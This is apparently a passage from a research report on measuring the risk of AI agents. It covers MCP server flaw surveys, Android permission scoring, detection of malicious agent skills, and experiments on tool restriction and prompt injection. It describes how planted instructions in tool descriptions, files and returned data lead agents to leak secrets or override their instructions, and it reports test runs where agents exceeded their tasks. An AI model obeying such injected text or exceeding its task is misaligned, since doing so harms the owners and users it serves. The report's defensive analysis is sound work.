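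A list of tools also doesn't show how much autonomy an agent has. One owner of a coding agent may approve every command, while another may use a setting that skips the permission checks. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents in which 68 per cent set restrictive limits, typically allowing at most ten steps before a person intervenes. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* looks for approval steps in the applications that connect to servers, because that is where such steps would have to be.

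Public lists also miss companies' private tools, and they show little about how agents use general-purpose ones. A browser tool is a single entry whether the agent uses it to read the news or to download malware. Stein expects tool lists to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread.

The lists also rely on authors describing their tools accurately. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a program that can check this. It searches a server's code for signs of particular actions, then runs the server in a sealed container and records which files and network connections it uses.

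### One assistant under three classifications

The coding assistant from the start of the report reads its owner's email, writes files and runs commands. The table classifies these actions under Beek's scheme, NIST's functional taxonomy (which Stein also used) and the framework from Singapore's government technology agency.

| Action | Beek | NIST | Khoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Read-only search (the closest fit) | Perception: sensors | Interaction: other programmatic interfaces |
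| Writing files | Filesystem access | Action: running code | Operational: file and data management |
| Running commands | Process execution | Action: running code | Operational: code execution |

The assistant has three classes of action under Beek's scheme and two under NIST's. It has at least five under Singapore's, because Khoo and colleagues also list planning and choosing tools. Nearly every agent does both, so listing them doesn't help tell agents apart.

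If the owner removes the command tool, Beek's list shrinks to two classes and Singapore's to four. NIST's stays at two, because NIST puts writing files and running commands in the same class. An owner who measured the assistant's danger by counting NIST classes would see no change after removing what is probably its most dangerous tool.

The schemes differ even more if the owner adds a tool that pays invoices through a company's website. Beek's classes describe computing operations, so this tool would probably count as an HTTP request, as would one that fetches the weather forecast. Khoo and colleagues have one class for business transactions and another for communications that officially represent an organisation. Their scheme is the best of the three at picking out actions that could cost the owner money.

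NIST's other scheme, the grid of permissions and environments, records that strangers can write the email the assistant reads, which none of the columns shows. The experts at NIST's workshop also suggested sorting tools by whether their effects are reversible, how easily people can monitor them and how much discretion the agent has. Some recommended combining several schemes, which seems right, since a single list can't record all these differences.

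### How many servers have flaws

Estimates of how many servers contain flaws vary widely. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported a scan of 1,899 open-source servers with SonarQube, a general-purpose program that checks code against fixed rules. It found vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent of them, most often exposed passwords or other credentials. A second scanner, built for MCP, found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent. In tool poisoning, someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's description.

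In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) reported a rate twelve times as high. They scanned 222 Python servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars, and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86.0 per cent). The scan produced 15,962 findings in 51 CWE classes.

The researchers used two code-analysis programs, CodeQL and Joern, and ran a Cisco scanner on some of the servers. For Joern, a language model drafted 54 search queries, and the researchers corrected them until they ran without errors. A query that runs without errors can still flag code that isn't flawed, and the study gives no false-positive rate.

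The two studies sampled different servers and counted different things. Missing or faulty checks on who may use a server (CWE-862, CWE-306 and CWE-287) account for 53 per cent of Kumar and colleagues' findings. Whether these are flaws depends on where the server runs. A server may not need a login if it runs on its owner's laptop and only the owner's agent can reach it, but the same code on the public internet would let anyone use its tools.

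In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 public MCP servers in July 2026 and probed 414 of them with a purpose-built program. Of the servers probed, 380 (91.8 per cent) didn't use OAuth, a standard login system. Some of these had other protection, such as a fixed password, so fewer than 91.8 per cent were open to anyone. In one round of scanning, 106 of 464 servers let outsiders use their tools without credentials.

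Padilla's program looked for flaws by sending test inputs and checking the responses. In one case it instructed a tool to fetch an internal address that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggested that the server had tried to connect. Padilla reviewed the strongest findings by hand and had 68 vulnerabilities to report.

Across the confirmed servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. Each tool belongs on a list of available actions, and the missing control is arguably also a flaw. When strangers can reach a server, a list of actions and a count of flaws can therefore include the same problem.

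### Scoring the flaws

Kumar and colleagues went on to give each server a risk score. They took ratings from CWE and from CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, and multiplied them for each type of weakness:

risk = (likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit × ways of introducing it) × (typical severity × number of consequences)

server score = root-mean-square risk of its findings × log₁₀(number of findings + 1)

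The root mean square is a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values. The logarithm limits how much a huge number of findings can raise a server's score. If two servers have the same average risk, one with 99 findings scores only twice as high as one with nine.

Some of the inputs are weak. CWE has no likelihood rating for 76.4 per cent of its weaknesses, so the researchers filled gaps from CAPEC where they could. The input "ways of introducing it" counts the stages of development at which programmers can make the error, a number that has no clear connection to how likely an attack is to succeed.

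The headline result, that 47.6 per cent of the servers with findings are in the "High" band and 18.3 per cent in "Very High", also shows only how the servers compare with one another. The researchers took the logarithm of each score, scaled the results from 0 for the lowest to 100 for the highest, and divided that range into five equal bands. If every server's score fell to a tenth of its present value, every server would stay in the same band. The bands can help a maintainer decide which server to fix first, but they don't show how dangerous any server is.

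The confused-deputy weakness, which Kumar and colleagues connect with prompt injection, also scores only 5 out of 100. They acknowledge that the true risk depends heavily on which tools and resources the server can reach. An assessor would need a list of the server's actions to find this out.

### Trend Micro's sweep of 19,000 repositories

The most informative check on false positives comes from *Hunt Them All*. Oliveira and Fiser, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, used AI agents to search more than 19,000 repositories and then reviewed a sample of the results themselves.

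| Stage | Findings examined | Findings kept |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent searches the code | – | 17,558 |
| The same model looks for its own mistakes | 17,558 | Just over 15,000 |
| An agent with a different model checks a random sample | 2,287 | 438 |
| People review what is left | 438 | 93 |

Of the 2,287 sampled findings, 93 (4.1 per cent) were exploitable flaws. SQL injection was the most common type, followed by flaws that let an attacker run code and flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

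Oliveira and Fiser then multiplied 4.1 per cent by 19,000 repositories to get about 770. But 4.1 per cent is the share of findings that were exploitable, so they should have multiplied it by the 15,000 findings, which gives about 610 flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 repositories. At that ratio, 610 flaws would be spread over at most about 450 repositories, a little over 2 per cent of the total.

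The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 findings that the second model rejected. Oliveira and Fiser allow that the second model may have missed 40 per cent of the real flaws. That would raise the corrected estimate to about 4 per cent of repositories, still far below Kumar and colleagues' 86 per cent. The estimates differ partly because Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing logins, and partly because of their standard of proof.

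### When a scanner counts an action as a flaw

Of the 438 findings that reached human review, 56.4 per cent were wrong because the AI agent had ignored the context. In some, it had counted an available action as a flaw, reporting that SQL injection would let an attacker write to a database although the server already let its users do that.

Other scanners make the same mistake. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested two of them on servers with no known vulnerabilities of the kind it studies. One often flagged ordinary access to files or processes as evidence of compromise. The other was Cisco's, which Kumar and colleagues had used on part of their sample. Its language model classified tools from their descriptions, without analyzing their code, and so marked some as unsafe only because they were powerful.

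These errors raise the flaw counts of servers with powerful tools. If a researcher compared those counts with a list of actions, the two would agree, but partly because both had counted the same thing.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether a tool does something outside its job. First, their program works out which files a tool legitimately needs, using its description, settings and code. It puts a harmless file inside that boundary and fake credentials outside it. Then it runs three tests:

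1. It attacks the tool with no sandbox, and checks whether the reply contains the fake credentials.
2. It asks for the harmless file inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary, to make sure the tool still works.
3. It repeats the attack inside the sandbox, which should now fail.

This method confirmed 150 vulnerable cases. One was in Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. The server's "git_add" tool is meant to mark files in a project for saving. An attacker could give it the path of a file elsewhere on the machine, such as a private key, and a second tool would then display the contents. An assessor who read the tool's description would have listed an action confined to the project and missed that the tool could help expose the owner's secrets.

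The test applies the 2003 definition of a vulnerability, actual behaviour minus intended behaviour, to the question of which files a tool should be able to reach, which is narrow enough to answer. However, a language model drafts the limits on file access, and Huang and colleagues haven't measured how often those limits are right.

### Whether the two measures rank servers alike

No published study appears to have tested whether servers with more available actions also have more flaws. Audits of any kind are scarce, making up only 3 of the 50 papers that *Clawed and Dangerous* reviews. To run the test, researchers would first have to choose among widely differing measures of both actions and flaws.

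| Measure | What the researchers counted | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Code that may call a sensitive service (Guo and colleagues) | 11.2% |
| Actions | Any file access (Huang and colleagues) | 44.3% |
| Actions | At least one sensitive capability (Pynt) | 72% |
| Flaws | A vulnerability under SonarQube's rules (Hasan and colleagues) | 7.2% |
| Flaws | A possible file-access flaw, before testing (Huang and colleagues) | 65.7% |
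| Flaws | At least one CWE weakness (Kumar and colleagues) | 86.0% |

CVE records are too scarce to compare MCP servers by, although they would be the easiest flaw count to use. With many thousands of servers, nearly all would tie at zero. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 records that seemed to concern MCP and kept 24, after removing those in which "MCP" meant something else. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started from 116 and kept 35. It also found 18 valid reports in projects' public issue trackers that weren't among those 35, so about a third of the flaws it collected were missing from its CVE list.

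A count of confirmed flaws also can't rank most servers. If between 2 and 4 per cent of repositories contain an exploitable flaw, the other 96 per cent or more all have a count of zero, whereas a list of actions can still rank them. Counting unconfirmed findings would separate more of the servers, but those findings include the false alarms that powerful tools set off.

The measures should agree to some extent, because a server with thirty tools will usually offer more kinds of action than one with three and also has more code that could contain mistakes. The average server has about nine tools, both in Stein's data and in the 1,360 servers that *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) collected. Some flaws also require a particular action: a server must handle files to have a file-path flaw, and query a database to have an SQL injection flaw.

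The rankings could also differ, as they do for the invented search agent and office agent. A fair test would compare servers with similar numbers of tools and use flaws confirmed by running the server.

Huang and colleagues come closest to having the data needed to compare each server's actions with its flaws. They recorded file-related actions for 4,806 servers and obtained flaw-scan results for 4,292, but they published totals without comparing the two server by server. Their data cover only file-related actions and the flaws associated with them. Padilla's program also recorded each server's tools and gave the server a priority score based partly on the tools' names and descriptions. Those scores could be compared with the flaws the program found.

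Even close agreement between the two measures would not show that either predicts harm, because none of these surveys recorded attacks, incidents or losses. To collect that data, a researcher would need to know who runs each server and what later happened to those users. Stein's download figures roughly indicate popularity for about a fifth of the servers in that study. Many of the rest may have no users, in which case their flaws can't hurt anyone. Guo and colleagues found that more than half of the listings in MCP marketplaces were placeholders, copies, abandoned projects or otherwise of little value.

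It would also be hard to track the servers over time. When Padilla scanned the public internet again after three days, 193 of the 464 servers from the previous round had disappeared.

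## Tests of action lists against known outcomes

Researchers need cases with known outcomes to test whether a list of actions predicts anything. The surveys of MCP servers had no such cases, and few exist for AI agents of any kind, but many exist for phone apps. Android makes every app declare the permissions it wants, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and security researchers keep collections of apps known to be malicious. More than a decade before MCP appeared, they could check whether malicious apps request different permissions from ordinary apps.

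### Rare permissions in phone apps

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes how Android 2.2 sorted its 134 permissions into three levels. "Normal" permissions could annoy the user, "dangerous" ones could cost money or expose private information, and the third level was essentially reserved for pre-installed software. Phones listed an app's permissions before installing it. However, an earlier survey had found that 93 per cent of free apps and 82 per cent of paid apps asked for at least one dangerous permission, so seeing one on the list did little to help users decide which apps to avoid.

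Sarma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Android permissions*, examined how unusual apps' permission requests were, using 158,062 apps from the Android Market and 121 malicious ones. Lecture slides by Capps (2012), also titled *Android Permissions*, explain their signals. One is triggered when an app requests a critical permission that few apps in its category request. For example, a wallpaper app that reads text messages might trigger it, while a messaging app would not. Another is triggered when an app requests two permissions that are each fairly common but that few apps request together.

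Peng, Gates and colleagues (2012), in *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps*, turned rarity into a score. They began with θ, the share of ordinary apps that request a given permission. If apps chose each permission independently, the probability of an app's whole list would be the product of θ for every permission it requests and 1 − θ for every permission it doesn't. The score is the negative logarithm of that product, so an unlikely list gets a high score. Requesting one more permission changes the score by

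ln((1 − θ) ÷ θ)

The table works this out for two invented permissions and for a real one, READ_SMS, which lets an app read text messages.

| Permission | Share of ordinary apps requesting it (θ) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, very common | 80% | −1.39 |
| Invented, fairly common | 40% | +0.41 |
| READ_SMS | 2.33% | +3.74 |
| READ_SMS, treated as critical | 0.78% | +4.85 |

The first row shows that requesting a permission most apps have makes an app look more normal, which lowers its score. Peng and colleagues wanted a developer to be able to lower an app's score by dropping any permission, and never by adding one. Only internet access, which nearly every app has, was common enough to break this rule, and leaving it out of the score fixed the problem. But an app needs internet access to send out stolen data, so the score ignores an essential part of many thefts.

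The last row shows an adjustment for severity. A score based only on rarity rates rare harmless permissions the same as rare harmful ones, so a malicious app could lower its score by dropping rare permissions it didn't need. Peng and colleagues picked nine permissions as very risky and, in effect, divided θ by three for those and by two for another 17. A malicious app can't easily avoid these permissions because it probably needs some of them for the attack.

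They tested the scores on 71,331 market apps from 2011 and 378 malicious ones. A randomly chosen malicious app scored higher than a randomly chosen market app more than 94 per cent of the time. More elaborate models that grouped apps by type did only slightly better. Kirin, an older system with nine hand-written rules about permissions and their combinations, caught about 39 per cent of the malicious apps and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of the ordinary ones.

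A rule that flagged any app requesting READ_SMS would have outperformed Kirin on this data. The permission appeared in 59.8 per cent of the malicious apps and 2.3 per cent of the market apps, possibly because some malware intercepts the codes that banks send by text. But anyone proposing this rule in 2012 would have chosen it after seeing the malware, whereas Kirin dates from 2009. Peng and colleagues' basic score is a fairer comparison because it is trained only on market apps.

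These studies test predictions of whether an app is in a malware collection, not whether it causes harm. The 378 malware samples come with no record of how many people installed them or what anyone lost. The labels for the other group are also imperfect, since Peng and colleagues assumed that nearly all market apps were harmless. One developer had published more than a thousand near-identical apps that showed a picture, such as one of Justin Bieber, whenever a text message arrived. The version they examined requested 17 permissions, including several for its advertising networks and an unused one for intercepting phone calls. They found no obviously malicious code in it. Whether a high score for that app would be a false alarm depends on how much the phone's owner minds advertisers building a profile of them.

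### Permissions that apps don't need, and permissions they gain later

An app can declare more permissions than it uses. Felt and colleagues built a program that works out which permissions an app's code could need and compares them with those it requests. It flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8 per cent) as requesting too many. In a manual check of 40 apps, 39 of the program's 42 warnings were right.

Of the flagged apps that the program could analyse fully, 56 per cent had only one unnecessary permission. Many unnecessary permissions came from ordinary mistakes, such as confusing permissions with similar names or copying wrong advice from message boards. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81 per cent opened the phone's own camera app, which already had permission to take the picture. Unnecessary permissions are therefore a weak sign of bad intent, though they still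 make any flaw in the app more damaging.

An app's list of permissions can also grow without the user noticing. Android puts related permissions into groups, and once a user has approved one permission in a group, an update can add others without further approval. An app allowed to read text messages can later gain the ability to send them. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, examined 2.2 million apps with more than one version and found that 17 per cent had gained permissions in this way.

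Malware was more likely than harmless apps to have gained permissions silently, with an odds ratio of 1.35. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. If 17 per cent of harmless apps gained permissions silently, a ratio of 1.35 means that about 22 per cent of malicious apps did. For comparison, the odds ratio for READ_SMS in the 2011 data is about 62. Akanji and colleagues conclude that malware preferentially uses silent growth. The difference is statistically significant, as even small differences are with millions of apps, but it is nearly useless as a warning sign. Even in the quarter of apps with the most permissions, where the association was strongest, the ratio was only 2.06. On one phone monitored for 96 days, 13 apps gained permissions silently, including some with over a billion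 installations.

Permission scores also become less accurate over time. Peng and colleagues found that a model trained only on 2011 apps did well on apps that were unchanged a year later, but worse on apps from the next year's collection. *Understanding Concept Drift with Deprecated Permissions in Android Malware Detection* (2025) warns that detectors may become less accurate as Android retires some permissions and restricts others. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2023, reports that malicious apps keep their requests to a minimum to avoid detection. A score that worked on 2011 malware might therefore fail once malware authors know about it, as might a published score for agents.

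### Twenty-nine actions in agent skills

The closest equivalent to these studies for AI agents examines skills, which are packages of written instructions, code and descriptive information that people install to extend an agent. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) collected 49,943 skills from the public registry for OpenClaw. They drew up a list of 29 actions in seven classes and used it to record each skill's declared actions, based on its description and settings, and its actual actions, based on its code and instructions. They extracted both sets with ordinary programs and a language model.

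undeclared actions = actual − declared

unused declarations = declared − actual

The first line resembles the 2003 definition of a vulnerability but uses the author's description instead of the designer's intention. This makes it much easier to apply, because the description can be read, but the author of a malicious skill also writes its description.

Wu and colleagues then used a set of rules and a language model to classify each mismatch as hostile or innocent. The table gives the results for undeclared actions.

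| Class | Number of actions | Example | Share judged hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | Sending a web request | 37% |
| Filesystem | 7 | Deleting a file | 10% |
| Process execution | 4 | Running a command | 12% |
| Environment | 3 | Reading the machine's settings | Not given |
| Encoding | 3 | Compressing data | Not given |
| Credentials | 3 | Sending a password or key | 56% |
| Instruction-level | 5 | Overriding the agent's instructions | 96% |

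The percentages in the last column show how the classifier treats each class of action, not how often that class leads to harm, because nobody checked the judgements of intent against an independent source. The first of the 15 rules labels every instruction-level action as hijacking, so a figure near 100 per cent was almost inevitable for that class. Its entries also include "concealment" and "identity-hijack", which are names for attacks, whereas other classes contain actions such as deleting a file, which both good and bad skills do.

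Four further flags mark combinations:

- The skill reads data, encodes it and sends it out. Wu and colleagues' classifier judged 58 per cent of these cases hostile.
- It downloads something, saves it and runs it (86 per cent).
- It decodes hidden code and runs it (90 per cent).
- It moves data from one file to another, or from a file to the network, without declaring this (8 per cent).

Wu and colleagues conclude that combinations of actions signal hostility more than single actions do. The fourth flag doesn't fit that conclusion, since most of the cases it caught looked like routine data handling. Their method also records only the kind of destination data goes to, so it can't distinguish a skill that contacts its own maker's service from one that contacts a thief. Like the lethal trifecta, the flag identifies a possible route for data theft, which a legitimate skill may also need to do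 its job.

### How well the method detects malicious skills

A language model reads each skill together with the extracted evidence and labels the skill safe or malicious. A fixed rule can override a "safe" label if the evidence looks dangerous enough. On 906 skills with known labels, the method caught 92.8 per cent of the malicious ones and raised false alarms on 2.2 per cent of the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.949 out of a maximum of 1.

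The average combines very different results for artificial and real cases. Wu and colleagues generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills using two published methods, and the detector caught 96 per cent of those. The other 44 came from real malware, and the detector caught 28 of them, or 64 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 76 per cent. The 44 may also not be typical. Most of the 157 malicious skills listed in the source collection had disappeared from the web, and Wu and colleagues discarded 12 of the 56 they could retrieve because those 12 seemed to do nothing malicious.

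The table compares three detectors on the real malware and the harmless skills that came with it.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught, of 44 | False alarms, of 410 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (part of a Cisco scanner) | 17 | 68 |
| A language model reading the skill | 14 | 2 |
| The same language model with the extracted evidence and the override | 28 | 10 |

Comparing the second and third rows, which use the same model, shows that adding the evidence and the override doubled the number of malicious skills caught and multiplied the false alarms by five. The choice of model also had a large effect. With the same method, the number caught ranged from 24 to 38 across five models.

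A low base rate limited predictions of exploited flaws, and it matters here too. The next table applies each warning sign to 10,000 items, assuming that one in a hundred is malicious.

| Warning sign | Malicious items flagged, of 100 | Harmless items flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app can read text messages | 60 | 231 | 21% |
| Phone app breaks one of Kirin's rules | 39 | 396 | 9% |
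| Phone app silently gained a permission | 22 | 1,683 | 1% |
| Wu and colleagues' method flags the skill | 64 | 241 | 21% |

The rows can't be compared directly, because phone apps and agent skills are different populations, and the third row uses the 17 and 22 per cent from the earlier example. But they show how much the results depend on the rate among harmless items. An action that most legitimate software performs does little to separate attacks from legitimate software, even if every attack requires it. The method for skills is good enough to choose what a person should review, but at this rate four of every five skills it flagged as malicious would be harmless.

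Wu and colleagues also tested the step that finds the actions. Two people, one of them an author of the study, checked 150 mismatches to see whether the evidence supported the claimed action. The evidence supported it in between 88 and 98 per cent of the 122 cases where both reached a decision. Two language models from other companies checked a separate sample and upheld only 61 per cent of the claims between them.

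### Whether the actions or the mismatch make the prediction

A malicious skill may stand out because it does something dangerous, or because it does something its description doesn't mention. The published results can't separate these explanations, because the language model receives the declared and actual sets of actions, the data flows and the four flags together, and the override draws on both undeclared actions and dangerous combinations.

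The two overlap in one of the real cases, a skill for editing presentations that declared it would read, write and list files. A line hidden in a long code file gave an outsider remote control of the machine. The language model classified the skill as safe, and the override corrected this. The skill was decoding and running hidden code, which is unusual for any skill and which it hadn't declared, and either fact could have revealed the problem.

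A mismatch by itself is much too common to be a good warning sign. At least one appeared in 45,445 individual skills (91 per cent), while the classifier labelled 4,397 skills malicious. Even if all of those had a mismatch, fewer than one in ten skills with a mismatch would be malicious. Wu and colleagues attribute 81 per cent of the mismatches they classified to oversight, such as poor documentation or settings left over from a template. Felt and colleagues found much the same among phone developers fifteen years earlier.

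The phone studies suggest that actions can predict a good deal without any measure of mismatch. Peng and colleagues' basic score doesn't use an app's description or category. Sarma and colleagues' category signal uses a mild form of mismatch by comparing an app's requests with those of similar apps. According to Capps, it outperformed the signal that ignored categories. Context therefore probably adds something to the list of actions, although the size of the gain for agent skills is unknown.

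Wu and colleagues could use their existing data to measure how much the actual set and the mismatches each contribute to detection. They could run the detector with only the actual set, only the mismatches, and both, then compare the results on the 44 real cases and on newer ones. If most detections depended on the mismatches, attackers could easily evade the detector by describing the skill more broadly, for example as one that "connects to online services and runs scripts." That would be easier than removing an action that the attack requires.

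The two signals also suit different dangers. A mismatch is evidence about the honesty of a skill's author, so it is relevant to someone deciding whether to install the skill. The coding assistant that reads email and runs commands may have an accurate description, and therefore no mismatch, but a stranger can still send it planted instructions. For an honest agent that might be deceived or make a mistake, only the actions themselves are informative.

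### Taking tools away

Detection studies show whether dangerous software has a recognisable list of actions. An experiment can also shorten the list and observe whether attacks fail. AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, included an early experiment of this kind. Before reading any outside material, the model chose the tools it needed for the user's task, and the software withheld the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this tool filter cut the success rate of prompt injection from more than 50 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

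The filter worked well partly because many of the tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something. It couldn't stop the attack when the user's task needed the same tools, which was true of 17 per cent of the test cases. It was also less effective when the agent had to read something before it could know which tools it needed. Both problems would arise with an assistant that reads and replies to email.

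Later work tries to adjust the tools during the task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes AgenTRIM, which grants the least privilege needed at each step and aims to avoid both unnecessary and missing tools. Goel also tested a cloud agent that used GPT-5.1 and had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running commands, making web requests and running a software pipeline. In each of four situations, the agent ran ten times before a restriction and ten times after it. A run was unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended task, for example by reading or leaking a secret.

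| Situation | Restriction | Unsafe runs, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after | Does the tool list change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs only file access, but the agent can run commands | Allow only approved tools | 4 → 0 | 7 → 6 | Yes |
| A file contains planted instructions | Filter the content | 9 → 5 | 10 → 10 | No |
| Passwords or keys are within the agent's reach | Remove them | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | No |
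| A script would send secrets out | Check it against a policy | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | No |

Only the first row tests a shorter list of tools, and its result was nearly guaranteed, because the unsafe behaviour was using the command tool when file access would do, and an agent can't use a tool that has been removed. No secrets leaked in that situation even before the restriction. The restriction's effect on task completion is uncertain too, because the fall from seven completed tasks to six is a difference of one run.

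In the third row, the agent kept all five tools and finished every task, but it could no longer leak secrets because it had no access to any. An assessor who had only listed the tools would have given the agent the same rating before and after the change. Lists of available actions therefore need to record what each tool can access.

Filtering the content was the least effective measure and the slowest. It left half the runs unsafe and added almost 54 minutes of running time, because the agent kept retrying after material was filtered out. Checking scripts against a policy reduced running time, because the agent made fewer exploratory attempts.

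Goel says the experiment illustrates the risks and doesn't estimate how common they are. Situations designed to provoke unsafe behaviour tend to produce a lot of it, so the starting rates of 90 and 100 per cent are weak evidence about ordinary use. Such experiments estimate how a restriction changes the chance that an attack succeeds, but expected harm also depends on how often anyone attacks and how much a victim loses, which they don't measure. This experiment also can't support Goel's suggestion that many agent risks come from excessive authority and not from new vulnerabilities, because it assumes that the underlying software has no bugs.

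### The tools, the surrounding software and the model

Goel kept the model fixed and changed what surrounded it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, came close to doing both this and the opposite, which is to change the model and keep its surroundings fixed. They built a malicious test server for each of twelve kinds of attack and tried most of them against ten pairings of a model with a host, the application that runs the agent. They made 15 attempts per attack on each pairing.

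Some attacks turned on the host or the model, as these examples show.

| Kept the same | Changed | Kind of attack | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (GPT-4o) | Host: Cursor or fast-agent | Misleading tool description | 0% or 100% |
| Model (Claude Sonnet 4) | Host: Claude Desktop or fast-agent | Instructions in returned data | 100% or 13% |
| Host (Cursor) | Model: GPT-4o or o3 | Misleading tool description | 0% or 100% |
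| Host (fast-agent) | Model: o3 or GPT-4o | Instructions in returned data | 0% or 100% |

Changing either the model or the host could turn an attack's near-certain failure into certain success. GPT-4o resisted misleading descriptions in Cursor but not in fast-agent, mainly because of the standing instructions each host gives the model. When Zhao and colleagues put Cursor's instructions into fast-agent, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 6.7 per cent. Neither a test of the model alone nor a list of the agent's tools would have revealed this difference, because the model and tools were the same in both hosts.

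No model was safest in every test. On fast-agent, planting instructions in returned data never worked against o3, but an attack that altered the user's request worked every time. That second attack never worked against Claude Sonnet 4. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better, so the size of the differences is more informative than any particular rate.

Six kinds of attack succeeded on every attempt, whatever the host and model. In five of them, the damage came from the server's start-up settings or from malicious code inside the server, which the hosts didn't check. The model never saw this code, so a more capable or more cautious model couldn't have stopped it. The damage in these five depended on what the server's code had permission to do on the machine.

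Zhao and colleagues changed the host software and the model but didn't vary the agent's list of tools, and Goel changed the restrictions but used one model. Neither experiment can therefore show whether removing a tool matters more than replacing a model. The answer may depend on which model and tools the agent starts with. Suppose that a weak model obeys 40 per cent of planted instructions to send out private data, and a strong one obeys 10 per cent. Removing the sending tool brings both rates to zero, a drop of 40 percentage points for the weak model and 10 for the strong one. Replacing the weak model with the strong one lowers the rate by 30 points if the agent has the sending tool, but has no effect if the tool has already been removed.

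An experiment could estimate these effects by giving at least two models the same tasks, with and without the tool, and recording which attacks succeed and which legitimate tasks the agent completes.

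## Tests of model ability and whether they foresaw harm

The malicious-server experiments measured how well a model withstands attack, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations measure how much damage a model could help do, whatever tools it is later given. Developers use the results of these evaluations to decide when to release a model and how closely to guard it. Severe harm is too rare to show whether those decisions were right, so the best evidence on whether these evaluations predict anything comes from uplift trials.

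### From a threat model to a threshold

Shevlane and colleagues argued in 2023 for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The following year, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried out such tests on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered a model's ability to persuade and deceive, carry out cyberattacks, spread without human help, and reason about itself. The researchers found early warning signs but no strong dangerous abilities.

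An evaluation today usually has five parts:

1. **A threat model.** Evaluators describe how someone could cause harm and which steps a model would make easier. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call the methods for anticipating misuse immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it.
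2. **A proxy task.** Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon or attack a hospital, so evaluators choose a safe task that needs similar skills.
3. **Elicitation.** Evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, because a determined attacker would. They may give it tools and many attempts, or test a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests.
4. **A score.** This may be the share of tasks the model completes, or how much better people do with the model than without it.
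5. **A threshold.** The developer decides in advance what level of ability calls for stronger safeguards.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a good threshold as an if-then rule. If measured risk reaches a stated level, then measured protection must reach its own stated level, and a company that can't manage this should pause. They scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Companies may do more than their policies promise, but outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold that has no measurable condition,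 or check whether harm followed.

### Cyber ability, counted in flaws

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, is fairly concrete. OpenAI defines it as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had classified as Critical.

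Some of the evidence came from fixed tests. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attack code. According to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, Astra also succeeded in nearly 40 per cent of tests on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in about 12 per cent and used almost twice as much text. Astra ran in a special configuration called Daybreak Blue, which may account for part of the gap if the older model ran without it.

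Other evidence came from software in real use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra found two previously unknown flaws during testing and chained them together. ThaiCERT says the attacks Astra built could escape a browser's sandbox and give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

Two is a vulnerability count, but it differs in almost every respect from a count of two flaws in an agent.

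| | Flaws in the agent | Flaws the agent's model finds |
|---|---|---|
| Where the flaws are | In the agent's own software | In other people's software |
| Who is exposed | The agent's owner and users | Anyone running the flawed software |
| What raises the count | Worse code, or more people searching it | A stronger model, a longer search, or worse code in the targets |
| What patching does | Makes the agent safer | Protects the targets and leaves the model as able as before |

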